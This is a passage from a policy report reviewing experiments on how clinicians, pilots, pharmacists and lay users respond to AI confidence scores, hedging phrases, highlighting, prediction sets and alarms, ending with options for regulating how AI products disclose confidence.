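Clinicians and pilots might benefit more from a confidence score than the people in the online experiments. They know the task, they often have information the software lacks, and their training may help them recognise bad advice. But the results are mixed. Displayed confidence helped pilots avoid stalls in a simulator. Pharmacists who saw it caught more wrong drugs but also rejected more right ones. Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities did no better on average than without the AI.

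### Radiologists and uncertain predictions

Two of the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o also worked on a study of radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past Stanford patients. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

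The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. It gave a probability for each medical problem, for instance 40% for airspace opacity, a shadow that can come from fluid, pus or blood. This was its only output, so a number near 0% or 100% meant high confidence and one in between meant lower confidence. The radiologists then gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They were much better prepared than most chatbot users. They studied 50 examples of the AI's output, read about its past performance, and had to answer questions about the task correctly before starting.

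Most of these problems have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an AUROC of 0.85. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's judgment in the best possible way would have raised the AUROC to 0.88.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved an average of 18% closer to the AI's. But their accuracy did not significantly improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history was more useful, cutting their average error by 4%.

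The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction than without it when the predicted chance of a problem was below 20%, but worse when the prediction was uncertain. Predictions also helped when radiologists were unsure themselves, and did harm when they were already confident that the problem was absent.

This weakens the hope that displaying uncertainty will protect people from unreliable outputs. A radiologist who treated a middling probability as uninformative and relied on her own reading would have done no worse than without the AI.

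### Why experts misread a probability

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the way the radiologists changed their minds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,E+d\,\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the radiologist's own estimate, $p$ is the estimate after seeing the AI's prediction, and $E$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as the logarithm of how many times more likely such a prediction is when the problem is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner would have $b=d=1$ and would calculate $E$ given what she already knew. For the radiologists, $b$ was about 0.26 and $d$ about 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. The researchers call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found it.

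The AI made some readings worse because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate by only a quarter of the right amount still moves it in the right direction.

Suppose a problem affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of the problem at 10%. The AI then displays 40%. Because 40% is above 20%, she takes it as evidence for the problem and, with the weights above, raises her estimate to about 16%. But the AI may be reacting to the same shadow she has already considered. If the AI usually displays much more than 40% for patients who have the problem and whom she rates at 10%, then 40% is evidence against the problem, and she should lower her estimate.

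By the researchers' calculation, this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those, the AI increased their average error by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1% they should have moved the right way but too little, and their error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where they risked moving the right way but too far, it rose by 0.032. Together these almost cancel:

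$$0.225\times0.042-0.251\times0.095+0.524\times0.032\approx0.002$$

Better calibration alone would not fix this, because a 40% score that is right on average can still be far too high for patients who a good radiologist already thinks are unlikely to have the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose fitting the score to the user's own confidence. That would address the mistake more directly, but the radiologist would have to record her own estimate first.

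Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read which X-rays, given how the radiologists behaved. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. If a missed diagnosis was harmful enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. This arrangement depends on hiding the AI's uncertain predictions from radiologists, which a law requiring products to display every probability would forbid.

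The experiment compared an AI that displayed probabilities with no AI. No group saw the AI's answer without its probability, so a regulator can't use the results to isolate the effect of displaying it. Radiologists shown only "opacity present" might have been misled even more, since they would have seen the same message whether the probability was 55% or 95%.

### The right probability for the task

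In an earlier study of skin cancer, whether clinicians improved depended on which probability they saw. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, of whom 169 were dermatologists, 77 were training to be dermatologists and 38 were general practitioners. They sorted photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. For each photograph they gave a diagnosis alone and then reconsidered it with one kind of help:

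| Help on the screen | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

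All three AI displays came from the same neural network. It was 80.3% accurate on a test set, and current models are much stronger, but the difference between the displays still matters. A doctor who reads "84% malignant" has good reason to consider a biopsy, but still doesn't know which of the three malignant diagnoses to choose. A company could therefore comply with a loosely worded rule by showing an accurate probability for a different question from the one its users need to answer.

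The list of seven probabilities showed people which diagnosis the AI favoured as well as how confident it was. Nobody saw the favoured diagnosis by itself, so the gain of about 13 percentage points can't be attributed to displayed confidence alone. The probabilities probably had some influence, since people switched to the AI's first choice more often when the AI rated it far more probable than their own.

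### Pilots in icing conditions

An experiment with pilots comes closer to isolating the effect of the score. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, where a neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw its confidence, updated continually as conditions changed.

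Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can cause the stall they are trying to avoid. The pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

This comparison suits the question of a mandate because the first group had the equivalent of product B's uniform 75%, while the second had a score that could separate good advice from bad. The result also bears on the FDA's worry that people under time pressure rely too much on software, because these pilots benefited even though they had little time as they approached a runway in ice.

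Several features of the task probably helped. Pilots could tell within moments from the aircraft's behaviour whether a response was working, and they could try the alternative at once. A doctor who follows wrong advice about a tumour may not find out for months. The pilots were also instructors, and with 15 people in each group, a few unusually good ones could have affected the results. A junior doctor using an unfamiliar tool may not do as well, but the experiment shows that a changing score can improve both professionals' performance and how they feel about the system.

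Air traffic controllers are a natural group to study next. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how they learn from experience and colleagues when a tool is likely to be wrong, and how they check it against their other tools when in doubt. They are trained never to rely on tools alone. A confidence score could support these habits or give them more to watch. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a deliberately minimal screen for an AI that plans aircraft movements. Controllers would see the planned paths, the points at which the AI would issue instructions, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. They could ask for the reasoning behind a decision, but the basic screen has no confidence score, and the developers have not yet tested it with controllers.

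### The same AI with and without a score

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few recent trials that gave two groups the same AI and added a confidence display for only one. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with a reference image and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with the AI. The AI showed everyone whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched the reference. Half the pharmacists also saw a histogram of its predicted probabilities.

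The AI was normally right about 98% of the time. The researchers selected cases so that it made many more mistakes, which gave the pharmacists enough bad advice to react to. The last three columns show how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

| Bottle and advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
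| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Overall, pharmacists with the histogram were slightly less accurate than those without it. Lester and colleagues still conclude that it protected patients, because pharmacists who saw it were less likely to accept a wrong drug on the AI's advice. The evidence for this is very weak. In those cases, pharmacists made the right decision 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% without it, but with two such bottles for each of 15 pharmacists, the difference is only two decisions out of 30 (25 right instead of 23).

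The first row is better evidence for the same conclusion. Across all rows, the histogram group accepted about 1.2 wrong drugs per 100 bottles, compared with 2.3 for the other AI group, but rejected 5.7 correct ones instead of 3.5. The histogram was therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, which it surely is.

The balance would be different in a real pharmacy, where far fewer than 24% of bottles contain the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues report that an average American community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. Suppose 1.5% of those reached the pharmacist with the wrong drug, the AI's advice was right, and pharmacists reacted as they did in the trial. The histogram would help them catch 0.8 more wrong drugs a week but lead them to reject 61 more correct ones. They would probably adapt to the false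 alarms, and might start to ignore the histogram.

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong and made them more cautious. That explanation fits the third row but not the fourth, where the histogram group wrongly rejected fewer drugs. Those pharmacists may sometimes have seen that the AI had little basis for its objection. A histogram of 50 predictions is also hard to read at a glance, and a simpler display might have caused less doubt about correct advice.

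The histogram group was also faster in each of the four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. But the groups were small, and the pharmacists with the histogram were about seven years younger on average. Only one of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. These differences in age and experience may explain some of the difference in speed.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also compared an AI's advice with and without probabilities, but in a weaker design. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists, judged whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis. The researchers then added probabilities and, in the last two rounds, also marked where the tumour might be. Each round had ten images,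 and everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain differences between rounds.

When the AI showed a top probability below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with its advice less than when they saw no score, and they took about 50% longer to decide. They might have slowed down anyway, because the images on which the AI was unsure were probably harder. A score of 90% or more did not significantly increase trust or agreement.

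Rezaeian and colleagues report that high confidence scores also made clinicians slightly less accurate, which they attribute to over-reliance. Their figures give little support for this. The estimated drop was 0.015 with high scores and 0.087 with low ones, yet only the smaller drop was statistically significant. That would require the estimate for low scores to be about thirty times less precise, which is implausible because both estimates came from the same 28 people. One of the numbers may be a misprint.

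A score can also raise trust without evidence that decisions improve. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn around diseased areas on spinal scans. When they also saw where the AI was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39, and they rated the outlines higher for quality. These ratings and times don't show whether the physicians saved time by looking harder at the uncertain areas and skipping the easy ones, which would be welcome, or by simply checking less, which would be dangerous.

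### What records from hospitals can show

Hospital records show what clinicians do with a product over years, whereas experiments use selected cases and usually last an hour or two. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 scans and followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced FDA-approved software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

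Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it did not. At first they rejected 30% of its flags, but that fell to 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the speed of diagnosis and patients' mortality stayed about the same. Some radiologists rejected half the flags, while others accepted almost all of them.

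The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good product or that they stopped checking it. Suppose that 15% of the flags were false. Out of every 100 flags, the radiologists must then have rejected at least 15 correct ones at the earlier rate and accepted at least three false ones at the later rate. We would need the true diagnoses to know which error was more common, because an unchanged death rate is too crude a measure.

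These agreement rates are for a yes-or-no result, so they can't show what a confidence score would change. A hospital that displayed a score could compare how often radiologists reject flags marked 60% and flags marked 95%. If the rates were the same, the score would not be influencing the radiologists. If the rates differed, the hospital still wouldn't know why, because radiologists may reject more of the 60% flags based on the scan alone. Hiding the score from some radiologists would solve this, and a hospital system that introduces software one site at a time could easily do so.

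Some clinicians notice when AI shows no sign of doubt. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Physicians in the study worried that an AI that always gives an answer can seem certain when they would still be weighing several possibilities. Their complaint is a reason to indicate uncertainty in some way, though a product that declined to answer would address it as well as one that displayed a percentage.

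### How experts compare with ordinary users

Professionals and online volunteers are hard to compare because their tasks are so different. The skin cancer study offers a fairer comparison because people with different levels of experience used the same display. The least experienced changed their first diagnosis 26% of the time and the experts 15%. The researchers took quick answers as a sign of confidence. Experts gained about 13 points on cases where they had hesitated and nothing on those they had answered quickly. The least experienced tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they had been confident.

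Expertise gave much less protection against wrong advice. For 155 of the participants, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. A median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and even the experts did worse. Confident errors misled people who could have answered correctly on their own, as high labels on wrong answers did in the logic puzzles. Physicians may not learn to correct such errors through experience, either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that they, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

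Over-reliance also occurs when the AI displays no confidence score. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors use AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. After wrong guidance from the AI, the doctors wrongly changed their minds 16.4% of the time. In those cases, they tended to be unsure and the AI's assessment was often unstable. A low score might have led them to keep their first decision, or it might only have confirmed what they already knew, that the case was difficult.

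Under-reliance seems at least as common among professionals as among volunteers. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. Seniority would be a poor way to choose who sees the AI's predictions, because neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 48% improved with the AI, and those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This fits the fact-checking experiment's results on overconfidence, so hospitals should give clinicians feedback on their own mistakes as well as training on the software.

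Whether displayed confidence saves time depends on the display and on what happens after a decision. Volunteers in the fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and the pharmacists and the physicians reviewing spinal scans worked faster with information about uncertainty. The breast clinicians slowed down when the score was low, as they should after a useful warning. But time per decision can be misleading because it leaves out the work that follows. In the pharmacy described above, the histogram would save at most 39 minutes over a week's 1,215 prescriptions. If each of the 61 extra rejections took a minute to resolve, the pharmacists would lose more time than they gained.

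## Choosing how confidence is shown

The histogram didn't slow pharmacists down, but it led them to reject good drugs. A percentage, a phrase, a coloured mark or a second suggested answer could have conveyed much the same information about the AI's uncertainty. Few experiments compare these forms directly, and most of those that do used AI models from 2024 or earlier. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but people's reactions to the displays have probably changed much less.

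### Percentages and the chance of rain

A percentage lets people with different priorities use the same display. A doctor who would biopsy above 5% and one who would biopsy above 20% can both act on "15% chance of melanoma", while "melanoma unlikely" could mislead the first. An auditor can also check a percentage directly. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show what it is a percentage of, so Warren and colleagues' interviewees read "85%" in several ways.

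Weather forecasts show how the public interprets probabilities, which American forecasters have published for rain since the 1960s. A 30% chance means that any given place in the forecast area has a 30% chance of measurable rain during the forecast period. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported a survey that asked passers-by in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30% of the area.

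Susan Joslyn and colleagues found in 2009 that fewer people made this kind of mistake when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. A chatbot could likewise write "85% likely to be right, 15% likely to be wrong", which is hard to mistake for a claim that 85% of the reply is accurate.

People can also make good decisions with a probability they couldn't define. In a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants decided when to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the chance of freezing as well as the forecast temperature decided better than those who saw only the temperature. As with the biopsy, the right choice depends on whether the chance of ice is above a threshold set by how bad each mistake would be, and a forecast of 1°C doesn't include that chance.

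This study compares decisions made with and without a probability, which studies of AI often fail to do, but its setting was favourable. The participants made the same decision repeatedly, knew what each mistake would cost, and soon found out whether the road had frozen, all advantages that the woman with eleven drugs lacks.

### Doubt in words

A chatbot can put its doubt into the reply itself. Readers find this natural, but the phrases have no fixed value. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

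| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The 4% is more worrying. If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" about answers that are right 60% of the time, as product A's weaker answers are, people who react this way will reject many correct answers.

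A regulator could define the words that products use to express confidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. But David Budescu and colleagues found in 2014 that people in 24 countries took the panel's terms to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their readings closer to the official ones, so a mandate that allows words should probably require numbers with them.

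In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedging affects decisions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt.

| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
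|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 9 percentage points, and the impersonal one had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People were still most accurate without this very unreliable AI, mainly because nearly everyone who didn't have it searched the internet.

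The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. Within the first-person group, people were right about as often when an answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it was not (73.6%). Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from people becoming warier of every answer, which a good disclaimer might also achieve. Hedges placed mostly on wrong answers could help more. They would also hurt the product commercially, since people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system.

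Kim and colleagues advised regulators to avoid blanket requirements on how AI expresses uncertainty until more research was done. Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, draws on their study. It recommends hedging phrases but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and it advises developers to test them with their actual users.

Ordinary chatbot prose leaves out much of the available information about how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether the answers of three older models were right, using only the models' written explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' judgments scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.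 Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low scores and "I am sure" for high ones. But participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Like the volunteers in the census experiment, they could use a warning only if they had a better way to find the answer, and they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the AI. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions.

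### Marking the doubtful passage

Highlighting can direct the user to the one doubtful part of a long reply, such as a dose, which a single phrase about the whole reply can't do. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used an AI search tool to compare the cargo space of cars. In one comparison, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement. In that comparison, 26% of people chose the right car when the text was plain, 53% when low-confidence numbers were red, and 58% when high-confidence numbers were also green. Most of the gain came from people who saw the red number and searched again.

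The researchers made this unusually easy by giving the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one in that comparison, so a second search usually gave the right figure. Real chatbots can repeat a mistake each time the user asks. Still, the display in the experiment prompted people to check the right thing, as its supporters hope it will.

Highlighting works less well when it marks the wrong kind of doubt. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers corrected code written by an AI, with three kinds of display:

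| Display | Average time per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Highlights where the AI gave its text a low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Highlights where a programmer would probably need to edit | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

The differences in tests passed could be chance, but programmers were clearly faster with the third display than with the second. A low probability often meant only that the AI could have chosen another name or begun a new line differently. One programmer called these marks "noise" and ignored them. The better highlights are also much harder to produce. The researchers based them on edits that six other programmers had made to the same code, and a product can't collect such edits for code it has just written.

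Even a plain notice may do as well in a short experiment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) randomly assigned about 400 people to different versions of GPT-4o's advice, including advice on two difficult questions from the American law school admission test. One version coloured words to which the model had given a low probability. Another ended every reply with the same reminder to verify the information. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's:

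| Version | Rejected wrong advice | Accepted right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Same reminder on every reply | 56% | 71% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance but may have increased under-reliance, although the drop from 66% to 52% was not statistically significant. It also lowered people's opinion of the tool. The reminder balanced the two better on these questions, but no version significantly improved final accuracy, and none reliably improved the balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each person answered only four questions, too few to get tired of the reminder, and might stop reading it after a few hundred replies.

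### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set replaces a single answer and its probability with a list of answers that includes the right one at a stated rate. For example, a developer of software that sorts skin photographs into three categories may want the right diagnosis to be on the list at least 80% of the time. The software could build its lists from nine past cases with known diagnoses, though a real product would use hundreds.

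1. For each past case, the developer notes the probability that the software gave to the correct diagnosis. The nine figures are 95%, 90%, 88%, 80%, 75%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%.
2. The developer calculates (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 and takes the eighth-highest figure, which is 30%.
3. For every new patient, the software lists each diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

When a patient's photograph gets 85% for a harmless mole, 10% for melanoma and 5% for something else, the patient sees one diagnosis, the mole. When the scores are 45%, 35% and 20%, the patient sees both mole and melanoma, and the longer list signals more doubt.

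The 80% holds even if the software's probabilities are not calibrated. If the new patient resembles the past ones, the probability the software gives that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten cases. The diagnosis is included in the list if its probability ranks in the top eight, which happens at least eight times in ten.

For a 90% guarantee, the developer would take the ninth figure, 10%, and the first patient's list would grow to two diagnoses and the second patient's to three. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that shorter lists indicate a better product, because the method fixes the accuracy in advance. A useless product could meet an 80% guarantee by listing every diagnosis for four patients in five and none for the fifth, so an auditor has to measure the length of the lists as well as accuracy.

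The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it may fail for a particular group or for the patients with the longest lists. It no longer holds if a hospital's patients differ from those in the developer's sample.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists on 450 people, who identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. One group had no help, one always saw the AI's top three answers, and one saw lists of varying length that were as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. People who saw the varying lists were the most accurate on all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw the top three. The varying lists did not consistently save time. On two of the tasks, the AI's own first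 choice was more accurate than the people it helped. One of these was emotions, where the AI was right 67% of the time.

That trial didn't include a display of one answer with a percentage, so it doesn't show that a list is the better display. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared lists, called prediction sets, with a single-answer display. On easy images, people did no better with lists and sometimes did worse. Lists had some advantage on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the lists were short.

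*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has defined the best way for a person to use a prediction set. The set doesn't show which of two diagnoses is more likely, and it can leave out a diagnosis that matters. The first patient in the example sees only "mole" at the 80% level, although the software gives melanoma a 10% chance. A doctor who thinks 5% is enough for a biopsy would want to know that. Prediction sets suit decisions where all mistakes are about equally bad, which is rare in medicine.

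### Alarms with several levels

People who are busy with something else may not have time to read a list or a percentage. In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms for them, with different signals for probable and possible dangers. The cockpit colours described earlier instead show how fast the crew must act.

The benefit comes from knowing which alarms to check first. Suppose a monitoring system raises 100 alarms a week and 30 are real. A nurse with time to check 35 of them would find about 10 real ones by picking at random. Now suppose the system marks 35 alarms red and the other 65 amber, and that 26 of the red alarms and 4 of the amber ones are real. The nurse could then find 26 real alarms by checking the red ones.

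In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared simple alarms with likelihood alarms in a study where people had to respond to alerts while doing another task. Those with likelihood alarms trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more often and performed better on both tasks. When people could check alerts against the underlying data, they handled the alerts better with either system, but the checking hurt their other work only with simple alarms.

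These were laboratory tasks, but they resemble hospital monitoring more closely than most chatbot experiments do. If the nurse learns that amber alarms, the lower level, are nearly always false and stops looking at them, four real emergencies a week will go unnoticed. A hospital would still have to decide who checks the amber alarms and how soon.

### Withholding the answer

A product can also withhold answers when its confidence score is low. Product A from the earlier example could show only the answers it marks 90%, but product B marks every answer 75%, so it could only withhold answers at random.

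| Policy | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B shows everything | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0 |
| A shows only answers marked 90% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 300 |
| B shows a random half | 500 | 125 | 25% | 375 |

Product A can't get the error rate below 10%, however many answers it withholds, because its marks don't distinguish between the answers in its better half. Real models face similar limits. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), most methods of estimating confidence reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting errors from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers.

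Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on who answers those questions instead. If the pharmacist who is right 70% of the time answers them, overall accuracy is 80%, the same as when she used the confidence marks perfectly, and she never has to interpret a percentage.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar advantage in visual puzzles. People who saw the AI's probabilities solved 60.5% of them. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. They calculated this after the experiment, from the same people's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested in its own trial.

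When a product withholds an uncertain answer and no person takes over, the user usually still has to find an answer elsewhere. Someone whose chatbot declines to give a drug dose may call a pharmacist, but may also ask a less cautious chatbot. Withholding also imposes the same confidence threshold on every user, which is reasonable for drug doses but would be irritating for questions about houseplants.

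### Explaining the doubt

None of these displays shows users what the problem is. A programmer who saw the better highlights in the code experiment complained, "I do not know if I need to delete it or add something". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining the sources of a fact-checking model's uncertainty, such as conflicting evidence. For the woman with eleven drugs, "the right dose depends on a kidney result I don't have" would be more useful than "60%", because she could find the result. The FDA similarly advises flagging missing data.

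Such an explanation has to reflect how the model reached its output, though, and a fluent one may not. Sun warns that inaccurate explanations can give users unjustified confidence. Calibration tests won't catch this problem, because they rely on counting wrong answers, and auditors have no similarly simple way to check a model's reasons.

Cohen and colleagues made the most recent comparison of explanations with percentages, though the explanations they tested argue for the answer instead of describing the uncertainty. In groups of 20, people answered ten law-test questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six.

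| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right overall | AI's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations were clearly the most helpful, but the ranking was different in the visual puzzles. There, people who saw explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. This difference could be due to chance, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate.

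This is probably because readers can follow a written argument and notice where it breaks, but find it harder to check a verbal account of a visual pattern against the picture. The older studies mostly tested whether a display works, while this one suggests that the same kind of display can work for one task and not for another. A law that required percentages everywhere would have given the law-test group the least helpful of the four displays.

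### Matching the form to the use

In the table below, "evidence" means that an experiment compared the form with an alternative on a similar task, and "judgement" means that nobody has tested the match this way. Many of the experiments were small.

| User and decision | Time available | Harm from a mistake | Suggested form | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who repeats a decision with known costs | Hours | Moderate | Percentage | Evidence from weather forecasts |
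| Patient asking a chatbot about a drug | Minutes | High | "I'm not sure, but…", with an instruction to ask a pharmacist | Evidence for the phrase, judgement for the instruction |
| Person looking up facts that are easy to check | Minutes | Low | Highlighting of doubtful figures | Evidence from one favourable experiment |
| Programmer correcting AI code | Minutes | Moderate | Highlighting of likely edits | Evidence of faster work, none of better code |
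| Reader checking a written argument | Minutes | Moderate | Explanation | Evidence from small groups |
| Doctor choosing between diagnoses | Minutes | High | Probability of each diagnosis | Evidence from the skin cancer study |
| Person sorting unfamiliar images, with all errors equally bad | Seconds to minutes | Low | Prediction set | Mixed evidence |
| Operator with another task to do | Seconds | High | Alarm with two or more levels | Evidence from laboratory tasks |
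| Anyone with a qualified person ready to take over | Enough for a handover | High | Withhold the answer and pass on the case | Mostly judgement, supported by calculations |
| Anyone with nobody to take over | Any | High | Reason for the doubt and a safe next step | Judgement |

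## Writing and enforcing a requirement

A law doesn't have to choose between a percentage and a colour. It can leave the form to the company and decide how much the company must disclose, and when. There are six main options, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Requirement | Burden on the company | Likely benefit | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy notice | A line of text | Small, since every answer gets the same line | Whether the notice appears and is legible |
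| Calibration results in the documentation | A graded test of each version | Helps hospitals and employers choose a product | A fresh sample of graded answers against the published figures |
| Score on request | A tested score, calculated when a user asks | Helps the few who ask | Whether the scores are accurate, and how often users ask |
| Warning when confidence is low | A tested score for every answer, and a threshold | Directs users to the answers that most need checking | What share of wrong answers, and of right ones, gets the warning |
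| Score on every output | A score that is accurate across its whole range | Lets users apply their own thresholds | Calibration and discrimination |
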